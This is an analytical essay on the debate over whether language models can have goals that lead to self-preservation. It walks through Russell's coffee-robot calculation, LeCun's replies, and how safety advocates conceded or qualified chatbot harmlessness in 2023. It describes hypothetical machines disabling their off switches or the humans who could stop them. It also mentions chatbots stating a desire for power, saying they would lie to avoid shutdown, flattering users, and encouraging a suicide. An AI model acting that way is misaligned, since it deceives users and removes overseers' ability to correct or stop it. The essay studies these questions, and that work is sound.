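# How AI safety advocates answered the claim that language models have no goals, and where they conceded too much

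## The self-preservation argument and the objection that language models have no goals

In the usual form of the self-preservation argument, a capable AI system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, because it cannot reach the goal if it is off. It may therefore resist people who try to shut it down, even though nobody built in a fear of death. Since chatbots such as ChatGPT became popular, a common objection has been that the argument does not apply to them, because they run on language models, which only predict text and so have no goals that survival would serve.

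Many AI safety advocates (researchers and writers who want to prevent the severe harm advanced AI could do) partly agreed with this objection. Some agreed that today's chatbots are harmless. Others said that only future systems that act by themselves would be dangerous, or that a machine would protect itself only if a person told it to. How much they conceded depends on what the argument establishes and what the objection denies, and people on both sides have been unclear about this.

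### From text prediction to agents

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, explains in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026) why this works for language. Nobody can say exactly which word will follow, but the number of possible words is finite, so a model can assign a probability to each one. In training, the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. The usual penalty is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is about 0.7 when q is 0.5 and about 4.6 when q is 0.01. A system trained this way is a next-token predictor. To produce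 an answer, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text.

This first stage produces a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text. A base model continues documents. If a user types in a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, because the internet contains many lists of questions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. LeCun describes several methods. Experts can write good answers for the model to learn from. People can rate the model's outputs, and training then adjusts the model to favour the kind they rated highly. When the output is a program or a mathematical proof, a computer can run or check it, and success at the task replaces the human rating.

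An agent is an AI system that uses tools to complete a task in a series of steps, with little human input between them. Most current agents are language models run in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model then writes the next command.

### Russell's coffee robot

The best-known public argument about machine self-preservation began with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an essay that LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published on 26 September 2019. Its main point was that intelligence does not bring with it a drive to dominate. LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, joined the discussion in the comments, as did Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. The discussion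 is archived as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

Russell had already told Vanity Fair that a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", and that "any goal whatsoever" therefore gives a machine a reason to preserve itself. That universal claim later drew criticism. In the Facebook thread, Russell made the point more exactly with a toy Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choice in which an agent moves from state to state by taking actions, each action has known odds of leading to each next state, and some states carry a reward. In Russell's version, the only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for getting coffee therefore includes pressing the button.

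In this argument, staying on is an instrumental subgoal, something a system pursues only because it helps with another goal. Gaining access or resources can be an instrumental subgoal too. A "goal" here is an outcome that a system reliably steers towards as circumstances change, whether or not it feels or wants anything. "Self-preservation" is behaviour that keeps a system running or unmodified, whatever causes it.

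A milder version of the example, with numbers, makes it easier to see what the two sides disagreed about. Suppose the robot can disable its own off switch and leave the human alone. Fetching the coffee is worth 1. The chance that someone switches the robot off before it finishes is p. Disabling the switch costs the robot c in time and effort, and the designer has added a penalty k for doing it. Then:

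- if the robot leaves the switch alone, it can expect 1 − p;
- if it disables the switch, it gets 1 − c − k.

The robot disables the switch only if the second number is larger, which means only if p is greater than c + k.

Take p = 0.1 and c = 0.02, and suppose the designer never thought about the switch, so k = 0. Leaving it alone is worth 0.90 and disabling it is worth 0.98, so the robot disables it. Now set k = 0.2. Disabling is worth only 0.78, and the robot leaves the switch alone. Any penalty above 0.08 would have done the job. (Russell's own example is roughly the case where c and k are both zero, which is why any chance of shutdown, however small, was enough.)

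With the same penalty of 0.2, however, the robot goes back to disabling the switch once the chance of shutdown rises above 0.22. If the task is worth V instead of 1, the robot disables the switch when pV > c + k, so at p = 0.1 the penalty fails for any task worth more than 2.2. A designer therefore has to choose k for the worst case.

The coffee calculation proves only a conditional claim. If a system chooses its actions by how much they can be expected to help bring about an outcome, a shutdown would block that outcome, and preventing the shutdown would hinder the outcome less than the risk of shutdown does, then the system will prevent the shutdown. This requires no hatred, fear or ambition, but it assumes that the system plans for an outcome, takes account of the switch as an obstacle, and has some means of disabling it. The calculation can't show whether any real machine meets those conditions.

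*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, borrows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's distinction between the claim that power would be useful for a wide range of goals and the further claim that intelligent agents will in fact seek it. Russell's robot illustrates the first claim for a single goal, and it satisfies the second only because Russell defined it as something that carries out the best plan.

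### LeCun's safeguards and the rest of the 2019 exchange

LeCun did not dispute the arithmetic, but replied, in effect, that nobody would leave k at zero. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives "without some safeguard terms in the objective". Later in the thread he compared Russell's worry to the observation that cars without brakes would kill people, which he considered true but beside the point because nobody would leave out the brakes.

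LeCun also argued that once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no more reason to stay on and anyone can turn it off. He said designers would keep a way to add terms to the objective if the machine behaved badly in unexpected ways, much as education and laws do for people. He added that even a very intelligent machine can be physically attacked, and that a second machine built only to neutralise a rogue one would win given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. He also thought that instrumental subgoals influence behaviour much more weakly than built-in objectives do.

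The first of these works for the coffee example because fetching coffee is a task with an end. It works less well for the example that opened the comments, in which a participant, Elliot Olds, imagined an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, since that task is never finished. In that case, LeCun has to rely on his safeguard terms.

Zador asked who had decided that switching off the human was the best solution. He said that a robot that is not all-powerful would risk retaliation, while an all-powerful one would have endless alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that pressing the button was optimal in the problem as he had defined it, and that researchers were also trying to avoid a robot nobody could ever switch off. His second point seems right, because Zador's forcefield is equivalent to the disabled switch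 in the milder example above and would lead to the same loss of control, only less violently.

The more serious disagreement was about whether designers get objectives right. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the thread, wondered why anyone would build machines that do not share human values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell replied, citing social media software built to maximise clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. He took this as evidence that companies can correct a bad objective, while Russell thought it showed that a company had put the wrong objective into an extremely powerful system in the first place. Both interpretations fit the episode. LeCun eventually framed the dispute roughly correctly, as a question of how likely people are to accidentally build a system that has a bad objective they cannot modify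 and enough power to threaten humanity.

Bengio, who moderated in effect, thought it came down to whether people can handle mismatches between human values and machine objectives. He guessed that LeCun and Zador would be content with a 99.9% chance of success, and that Russell would not accept the remaining risk. (He also worried about reckless or greedy humans, a separate matter from what the machine itself would do.)

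The debate had been about a machine that plans until LeCun wrote, near the end, "Essentially no AI system today is autonomous." He said engineers train these systems in advance to optimise an objective, and the systems then carry out their task "with no regards to the objective". On this view, nothing inside existing systems compares 1 − p with 1 − c − k, so they differ from the coffee robot even without an added safeguard. In 2019 this was one comment in a long thread. After text predictors became the most famous AI systems, it became a standard reply to the whole self-preservation argument.

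### The objection in four premises

Written out in full, the objection has four parts, the last of which is its conclusion:

1. Training teaches a language model only to predict text.
2. A system that has learned only to predict has no goals of its own.
3. Without goals there are no instrumental subgoals.
4. So a language model has no drive towards self-preservation.

Few people state the objection this neatly, though the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen comes close. His *Why LLMs are Not Sentient* (2026) describes a language model as a network that has learned to predict the next word and that computes only when a prompt arrives. Between prompts, it is like a tool lying on a table. On this account, when a model produces text about its goals, or even about resisting shutdown, it is reproducing the way characters talk in the stories it learned from. Heylighen concludes that aligning present-day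 AI with human aims is a much less severe problem than many people assume.

Premise 1 most directly describes a base model, but Heylighen applied it to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which have also been through post-training. LeCun is more careful and talks about a "pure LLM" (large language model). In *Learning Abstractions* he says that systems that generate many candidate answers and select the best are no longer pure LLMs, and that they perform a very primitive kind of search. Anyone who relies on premise 1 therefore has to say which of these systems it covers.

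Most objectors focus on premise 2, for different reasons. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial, error and reward), addressed it in September 2025 in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, which is next-token prediction. Sutton answered, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." He argued that the system predicts the tokens it receives but has no influence on them. For Sutton, a goal has to concern something outside the system that the system can affect. When Patel brought up models that solve olympiad mathematics, Sutton granted that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof, and that people have in some way given it that goal.

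LeCun's argument is based on planning, which he says requires a model of the world that predicts what each possible action would lead to and a procedure that searches for the actions leading to a desired state. A pure language model produces one token after another and does no such search. In a debate with the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown, which The Decoder reported after LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, LeCun concluded that language models pose no existential threat at present because they cannot truly plan. He still supported the 2019 safeguards, but now for smarter future systems, which he said should have hard-coded goals and guardrails.

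The computer scientist Lance Fortnow made a more sweeping version of the objection in *Computers Don't Want*, posted on the blog Computational Complexity on 1 October 2025. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence. Fortnow wrote that a computer follows simple instructions, and that even if an AI seems to pursue goals, this is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency". He worried more about what humans would do with the technology.

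Fortnow, unlike Sutton, allows that a system may behave as if it had goals, and denies only that the goals are really its own. An experiment that showed a model steering towards some outcome would count against a critic who says models have no goals in the behavioural sense, but not against Fortnow. The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes the ambiguity in the word "goal" explicit in *What Does AI Want?* (2026). He separates the goals of evolved creatures, which are fixed drives bound up with a sense of self and an impulse to survive, from the "goals" of digital systems, which are narrow targets that depend on context. He says language models want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them, and quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan as saying that even a superintelligent AI would just sit there waiting for input. The coffee robot has no goals of Boudry's evolved kind, but it has one in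 the behavioural sense, which is all Russell's calculation uses.

Premise 3 is close to true by definition, since an instrumental subgoal is something pursued for the sake of another goal. Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, gives it the most careful treatment in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025). He points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that very different goals lead to the same subgoals, applies only to systems that actually pursue final goals. Many people who discuss the thesis drop this condition and apply it to anything sufficiently intelligent. Drexler argues that training, by default, selects for performance on tasks and not for self-preservation. He grants in a footnote that goal-directed and even self-preserving behaviour can still arise through reinforcement learning, imitation of people, or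 design choices.

That footnote bears on the step from premise 3 to the conclusion. Premise 3 alone rules out self-preservation only as a means to some further end. The conclusion that there is no self-preservation of any sort also requires the assumption that it has no other source. Drexler and Heylighen both describe another possible source, the human writing that models learn to imitate, though Heylighen regards the result as mimicry with no real desire behind it.

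### Claims that often come with the objection

In popular writing, the four premises rarely appear alone. An early example is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's manifesto *Why AI Will Save the World*, which Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, dates to 6 June 2023. Andreessen wrote on the website of his firm, a16z, that AI has no wants or goals "because it's not alive", and that it will not come alive any more than a toaster will. He also said that it had not been through billions of years of evolution. Very little of this concerns text prediction. In October 2026, Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, still traced the fear of an AI uprising to human emotions and drives that machines lack.

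The claim about evolution was the core of the 2019 *Scientific American* essay. Animals have survival instincts because of natural selection, and AI systems, which did not go through natural selection, need not have them. This is a reasonable enough argument against built-in drives. But Russell's robot has no built-in drive, which is why he complained that arguments about leaving such drives out missed his point.

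Claims about consciousness are a separate issue. Heylighen's main thesis is that language models are not sentient because they do not maintain themselves the way a living cell does. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo takes a related view in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). He argues that a machine that truly cared about its survival would need something organised like a body, with its own existence at stake in what it does. For such a machine, self-preservation would have to be the core goal, ahead of any task it was given, and could not be a subgoal. But whether a machine will disable its off switch is a question about behaviour, and Di Paolo's argument about caring doesn't answer it.

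The claim that language models do not understand the world does not reliably imply that they are safe. LeCun made this claim forcefully in April 2026, in the talk covered by Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that acting without that ability "might be dangerous". Sutton argued that language models are not really intelligent because they lack goals.

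Another criticism accepts that the machine has a goal but disputes Russell's conditional. Quanta Magazine put Geoffrey Hinton's case for machine self-preservation to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, had argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Mitchell replied that a person sent for a cup of coffee does not try to accumulate all the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop them. In terms of the calculation, people attach penalties to a great many things, and a cup of coffee is worth very little by comparison. Whether an AI system would be like a person in this respect does not depend on whether it began as a text predictor.

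### Which premises the safety advocates accepted

Advocates who said that the chatbots of their day were harmless accepted premises 1 and 2, and therefore the conclusion, for those chatbots. Advocates who placed all the danger in future agents also accepted premise 2 for language models, but they expected a later kind of system to have goals. Both groups could still accept Russell's conditional, because they denied only that existing systems met its condition.

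Advocates who said that a machine would protect itself only on human instructions accepted a stronger claim. They accepted premise 2 and made human orders the only exception to the conclusion. Their position was nearly the same as that of the Quanta essay, whose author saw no reason to fear an AI with a will to live "Unless, of course, we tell them to." That is hard to reconcile with Russell's conditional, in which the robot has a reason to protect itself even though it was told only to fetch the coffee.

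## What it means to concede a point, and when a concession grants too much

An advocate who says "fine, chatbots have no goals" has accepted the second premise of the objection, but how much that concedes depends on what the advocate means. The advocate may be assuming it for the sake of argument, describing the chatbots of that year, or making a claim about every language model anyone will ever build. These sound nearly alike in conversation, and the difference usually shows only later, when somebody builds a system that behaves in a new way.

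### One sentence in three forms

Granting a point for argument's sake means reasoning from a premise without endorsing it, to show that the other side's conclusion doesn't follow. An advocate might say, "Suppose chatbots have no goals. They learned from human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive, so one of them might still resist shutdown by imitation." The advocate disputes that a chatbot without goals would never resist shutdown, but hasn't agreed that chatbots have no goals.

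To make a factual concession is to agree that something is true of named systems at a stated time. One example is "The ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2022 has no goals." This claim could be false, and anyone who makes it should have some evidence, but the evidence only has to concern one product.

A concession in principle is agreement that something is true of a whole kind of system, with no date or condition attached, such as "Chatbots are language models, and language models have no goals." A critic can apply that claim to any language model, including one that nobody has built yet. If the advocate had conceded only that the ChatGPT of 2022 had no goals, the critic would also have to argue that a later agent was like it in the relevant respects, and the advocate could dispute that.

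Suppose that two years later a laboratory tests a new language model and finds that, in many different set-ups, it reliably disables whatever would shut it down before it finishes its task. The advocate who only supposed that chatbots have no goals would have nothing to retract. Neither would the one who said in 2022 that ChatGPT had none, though it would be fair to ask whether anyone had looked for them at the time. The advocate who said that no language model has goals would have been wrong, because a single counterexample refutes that claim. That advocate could reply that the new system is not a *pure* language model, since it has been through further training. That may well be true, but it narrows the original claim and so in effect withdraws it.

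People switch between the factual and the in-principle version without noticing, partly because English uses the same grammar for both. "Chatbots have no goals" can be a claim about chatbots now, like "taxis are expensive", or about chatbots at any time, like "whales are mammals".

### What a granted premise costs later

Philosophers of argument have studied the more general question of when a person may take back something they have granted. The standard treatment is Walton and Krabbe's *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), which Krabbe explains and extends in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (1999).

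Krabbe separates assertions from mere concessions. If I assert something, you may ask me to defend it. If I merely concede it, I don't have to defend it, but you may use it as a premise against me. You may use my assertions that way too, so every assertion is also a concession.

Concessions differ in how hard they are to take back. Krabbe calls a concession "free" if the speaker may withdraw it without explanation, at least in a relaxed discussion. It is a "presumption" if the speaker must give a reason to withdraw it, and "fixed" if the speaker cannot withdraw it without abandoning the discussion.

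His running example is about whether the weather will stay good for skating. In one version, Peter argues from the almanac, which Olga has always trusted completely. Peter may believe the almanac only superficially, for the sake of argument, but Olga can't easily dismiss it. An advocate who says "suppose chatbots have no goals" is in Peter's position, because the critic already accepts the premise.

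In another version, Wilma claims that the skating weather will hold because the almanac predicts a good season. Bruce points out that the almanac also predicts a storm. Wilma then asks why anyone would trust the almanac. She can ask this, but if she rejects the almanac, she also gives up her own argument and has to find other evidence, such as weather reports.

An advocate can also concede too much by arguing that language models have no goals and that the danger will therefore come from agents, a different kind of machine. A critic can answer that agents are language models running in a loop, so by the advocate's own premise they have no goals either. The advocate can then deny the premise, but the argument that the danger will come from a different kind of machine depended on it. If the advocate had said only that the ChatGPT of 2022 had no goals, the critic would first have had to show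 that tools, a loop and further training would not give it goals.

A second rule in Krabbe's account is that anyone who concedes all the premises of an argument must also concede its conclusion or withdraw a premise. For example, someone can't treat it as an open question whether language models would try to preserve themselves after granting that the models only predict text, that systems that only predict text have no goals, and that self-preservation comes only from having goals.

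Krabbe wants withdrawal to be possible but "just a bit costly". He thinks conceding would mean practically nothing if people could take back concessions whenever they liked, but also that a person who never retracts, even when faced with good arguments, is hardly reasonable. Someone who takes a statement back still cannot claim never to have made it.

This theory only partly fits the public debate about AI. Walton and Krabbe model a discussion between two people who keep to agreed rules, and Krabbe says that what is fixed in one discussion may be open in another. In public debate, no rule binds an advocate to a colleague's earlier concession. The harm is mostly to reputation, and it often falls on people who never made the concession. But building your case on a premise you may later want to drop creates the same problem with or without formal rules.

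### Why advocates concede anyway

The best reason to concede a point is that it is true. If a particular chatbot can't carry out a long plan, refusing to say so because a critic might use the admission would be dishonest.

Conceding may also help with specialists, who tend to dislike speculation. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked machine learning researchers about introductory writing on AI safety. Recurring complaints included too much philosophy, too much emphasis on fears and too little empirical evidence. An advocate who is frank about what current systems cannot do probably sounds more like a colleague to these researchers.

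Another reason to concede the point is to get off a bad topic. If an audience pictures the danger as ChatGPT plotting in a data centre, an advocate may be tempted to say "not that, something later" and move on to arguments that don't depend on what a text predictor is. Two answers in Field's (2025) survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, show where this temptation comes from. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk, one respondent wrote that "LLMs are non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another thought it was the assumption that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models.

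A concession can be persuasive without being true, and some advocates have worried about this. In the LessWrong discussion of the Gates and Burns post, one commenter suggested introducing the subject in the least controversial way possible, so that researchers might reach the harder conclusions themselves months later. Another was alarmed, and wanted advocates to choose arguments for their truth and not for how convincing they are. The first replied, reasonably, that he had never proposed saying anything untrue. Still, an advocate who chooses a concession because it will be well received has less reason to check how much it grants.

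### Does conceding persuade anyone?

Communication researchers have compared one-sided messages, which give only the speaker's case, with two-sided messages, which also mention opposing arguments. A two-sided message is refutational if the speaker rebuts those arguments and nonrefutational if the speaker does not rebut them.

*Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages* (Allen, 1991) pooled earlier studies and found that messages that rebut opposing arguments persuade best, one-sided messages come next, and messages that mention opposing arguments without rebutting them come last. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen et al., 1990) had found the same order in an experiment with 17 messages. Daniel O'Keefe's larger 1999 meta-analysis covered 107 studies and 20,111 participants, according to *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*, a summary for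 general readers. O'Keefe found that, outside advertising, rebutting the other side made a message more credible and more persuasive than a one-sided one, while mentioning the other side without rebutting it made no significant difference to credibility and made the message significantly less persuasive.

If that carries over to AI, it is mildly bad news for anyone who concedes a point to seem fair. An advocate who says "Chatbots have no goals, but I'm worried about later systems" leaves the critic's point unanswered, which is more like the messages that did worst. Saying "Suppose chatbots have no goals; your conclusion still doesn't follow" challenges the critic's reasoning, as the messages that did best tended to do. But this is an extrapolation, since the studies were not about AI, and mentioning an opposing argument is not quite the same as agreeing with it.

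The effects are also small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including whether to address opposing arguments. They found statistically significant differences, but these were small in practice, and a speaker can't count on them in any given case, even after accounting for the conditions that are supposed to matter. So an advocate has little to gain by conceding more than the evidence supports.

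There is less research on AI researchers. Gates and Burns ran a pilot with about 28 people, chosen at random from authors at three leading machine learning conferences in 2021. Each participant read or watched all eight pieces in a fixed order and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it. They gave the highest ratings to a series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and the lowest to a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI, a subject close to that of Russell's coffee robot.

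It would be easy to conclude that researchers prefer advocates who claim less. But as commenters on LessWrong pointed out, Steinhardt's posts barely argue for existential risk at all, so agreeing with them is cheap. The ratings also measured approval and not changed minds. And the runner-up was a talk by Gates which, one commenter noted, is about alignment and existential risk from start to finish. (Gates was running the survey, and thought the participants probably knew whose talk it was.)

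Field tried to measure whether reading changed people's minds. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, mostly from academics. Each respondent rated nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned passages, and rated the statements again. Three passages were by Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk, was the baseline. Respondents liked Russell's best, but no passage shifted beliefs significantly. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect.

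Field's baseline figures are more useful. Before reading anything, 37% of participants agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. Only 21% knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Those familiar with it were less likely to expect goal-free tools (29% against 41%). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. That's possible, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read it, and his sample included fellows of an AI safety programme, who are likely to be both worried and well read. None of his nine statements was about whether present-day chatbots have goals.

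The best-known test on a general audience was the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. At the start, 67% of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark. The official page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), records a three-point swing to LeCun and Mitchell, who won the debate.

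We can't conclude much from a three-point swing. As commenters on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* noted, the voting system failed at the end and people had to vote later by email, so those who bothered may not have been typical. Munk Debates (2023) also published a notice describing the result as "only 3 percent" of the audience changing their opinions, but many more people could have switched in both directions and still produced a net swing of three points. If a share s of each side had switched, support would have fallen by (0.67 − 0.33) × s, which is three points when s is about 9%. The side that starts ahead has more supporters to lose, so its share can fall slightly even when both teams are equally persuasive.

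Some viewers blamed how Bengio and Tegmark presented their case. A commenter on *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes* thought they had tried to avoid sounding panicked and ended up with a "vague and watered down version" of their arguments. That is one person's impression, and the vote can't confirm it.

By contrast, an audience at Harvard became more worried about AI on average after an event in March 2026. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed them before and after Nate Soares gave a short talk and answered objections from Greg Kestin, including the suggestion that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who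 had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. Everyone heard the objections, so the study can't show what effect they had.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the concessions that safety advocates made about language models. That would require a fairly inexpensive experiment in which randomly chosen listeners hear one of four versions of the same talk. The versions would omit the claim that chatbots have no goals, grant it for argument's sake, grant it as a fact about current products, or grant it in principle. Ideally, the researchers would go back to the same listeners after news of an AI agent misbehaving.

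### Four questions for judging a reply

With so little known about persuasion, it makes more sense to judge a reply by its content. Four questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Was it true when the speaker said it?
2. Did it grant more than the speaker's evidence supported?
3. Did it predict anything about later systems?
4. Did the speaker, or anyone relying on it, have to withdraw it?

Whether a claim is true and whether the evidence supported it at the time are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Someone who said in 2022 that no language model would ever pursue a goal was going well beyond the evidence, whether or not the claim later proved true. The evidence also has to concern the systems the claim is about. Findings about base models did not automatically apply to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had post-trained using human ratings before releasing it.

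The third question matters because a reply can be safe from refutation only because it is uninformative. Later systems can't refute "This chatbot has no goals", but a listener who wants to know whether to worry about next year's chatbot learns nothing from it. The in-principle version makes a bold prediction about later systems, so it does well on the third question but takes a large risk on the fourth. The most useful replies probably lie between the two, describing what is true now and what change would make it false.

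On the fourth, withdrawing a claim is different from updating it. Someone who said that the chatbots of 2022 were harmless and says in 2026 that some agents are not has updated a claim without withdrawing it. Someone who said that language models cannot have goals and now says that some do has withdrawn a claim. If Krabbe is right about what makes a discussant reasonable, withdrawing a claim openly is to the speaker's credit. It is worse when people quietly stop using a premise without retracting the arguments they built on it.

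### Hindsight and selective quotation

Readers in late 2026 know how language models developed, which makes some replies from 2022 and 2023 look more foolish than they were. Nobody could have cited experiments on agents that did not yet exist. But some points that now look obvious were already available. Russell had made his coffee argument in public years before ChatGPT appeared, and it did not depend on facts about any particular machine. Hindsight can also make an advocate who predicted trouble for a bad reason look wise once trouble arrives.

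Quotation causes a separate problem, because one missing word can turn one kind of concession into another. LeCun's remark in 2019 that "Essentially no AI system today is autonomous" is a factual claim. Without "today" it would be a claim in principle, and much easier to mock. Dropping "suppose" from an advocate's sentence likewise turns a concession made for the sake of argument into a sincere one. Safety advocates have also said so much over the years that a patient reader could find a quotation for almost any position. A few quotations can show that somebody made a given reply, but not how common it was, and a contradiction between two advocates doesn't show that either was inconsistent.

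Even friendly readers can misreport what a speaker claimed. An advocate's summary of the Munk Debate listed 10 to 50% as Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe. Bengio corrected it in the comments, explaining that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among a group of reinforcement learning researchers at a workshop.

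## Granting that today's chatbots are harmless

Someone who agrees that today's chatbots are harmless may be agreeing to any of three claims:

- A: current chatbots cannot cause a catastrophe.
- B: current chatbots do no serious harm.
- C: current chatbots show no tendencies that would matter in a stronger system.

Even if today's chatbots can't cause a catastrophe, they can still do serious harm or behave in ways that would be dangerous in a more capable system. A chatbot that encourages a lonely user to kill himself has done serious harm. Another chatbot may say that it would lie to avoid being switched off, and hurt nobody because it has no means of acting on this. Its developers would still want to know before giving its successor access to a computer network.

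A is about what a chatbot can do, and C is about what it is inclined to do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), whose authors included Yoshua Bengio and researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, proposed dangerous capability evaluations to measure what harm a model is able to do, and separate alignment evaluations to measure its propensity to do it. A developer who has run only capability tests may have good evidence for A but know nothing about C.

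### What advocates said in 2023

On 8 March 2023 the AI company Anthropic, whose founders started it largely out of concern about safety, published *Core views on AI safety*, an essay explaining its outlook. In it, the company wrote that it did "not believe that the systems available today pose an imminent concern". "Imminent concern" is vague. It plainly covers A, most readers would take it to cover B, and a hurried reader might take it to cover C too.

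Anthropic conceded much less in the rest of the essay. It listed ways in which AI systems had already departed from their makers' intentions, including toxicity, bias, dishonesty and "more recently sycophancy and a stated desire for power". (Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear.) It wrote that some of these "may be representative of the problems we'll encounter with human-level AI and beyond", which at the very least leaves C open. It also said it was very concerned about the short-term effects of rapid deployment on society, which is hard to reconcile with B. Overall, Anthropic granted A, and one loosely worded sentence near the end seems to grant more. Anthropic launched its own chatbot, Claude, six days later, so it also had a commercial reason to sound reassuring.

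The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, granted less. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. The letter did not ask anyone to withdraw existing products. But the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered "Absolutely not" to the question of whether it was unconcerned about present harms. It listed discrimination, misinformation and several other harms, and mentioned a news report of a person who had killed himself after talking to a chatbot. The institute seems to have accepted A in practice, since it was content to leave GPT-4 in use, but it explicitly rejected B.

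The journalist Kelsey Piper discussed the letter on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had doubts about a six-month pause but wanted AI development to slow down immediately. She expected the next generation of models to be "even more powerful and scary than GPT-4", which suggests that she already found GPT-4 scary.

Bengio, who had signed the letter, told The New York Times in June 2023 that "Today's systems are not anywhere close to posing an existential risk", as quoted in Business Insider's *One of the 'godfathers' of AI says that today's systems don't pose* (2023). He immediately asked about "one, two, five years" and said there was too much uncertainty. He conceded nothing beyond this claim about current systems.

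Bengio's own writing that month is harder to classify. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that "existing AI systems (that are not superhuman and not general-purpose) are already safe", though not always fair or accurate. The words in brackets may limit the claim to narrow systems, in which case it hardly concerns ChatGPT, or they may describe all existing systems, in which case he was calling ChatGPT safe. The first reading fits better with the rest of the document, where he warned that an AI good only at language could use dialogue to create "a manipulative emotional connection" with people and influence what they do. Still, a careless quotation could make the sentence look like a full concession of B.

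Anthropic again made the most careful statement, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (September 2023), which committed the company to certain precautions as its models improved. The company judged that Claude 2 and similar models "do not appear (yet) to present significant actual risks of catastrophe". It defined a catastrophe as harm such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model, that would not otherwise have happened. It said there was a real risk that the next generation would be different, and that deploying even the current models posed legal, ethical and safety risks. This grants A for named systems at a stated time, but does not grant B and barely addresses C.

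That definition of catastrophe would probably exclude a thousand separate suicides in which a chatbot played some part, because Anthropic had in mind single large events and direct damage. It said indirect harm was also important but outside the policy's scope. A reader who remembers only "no risk of catastrophe" could easily miss that exclusion.

Campaigners tended to be briefer. PauseAI's *FAQ*, written for the general public, asks whether the group believes GPT-4 will kill everyone and answers, "No, we don't think current AI models are an existential threat." This too is only A. But the page has no date, so "current" refers to whatever models exist when somebody reads it. A factual concession about GPT-4 can therefore become a concession about much later models without anyone deciding to make it.

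Some remarks from the period only sound like concessions. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said that chatbots were not more intelligent than people "right now", as far as he could tell. But he also called some of their dangers "quite scary", according to the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*. *Managing AI Risks* (October 2023) was mostly about future systems, but it also urged readers to prepare for "the amplification of ongoing harms, as well as novel risks".

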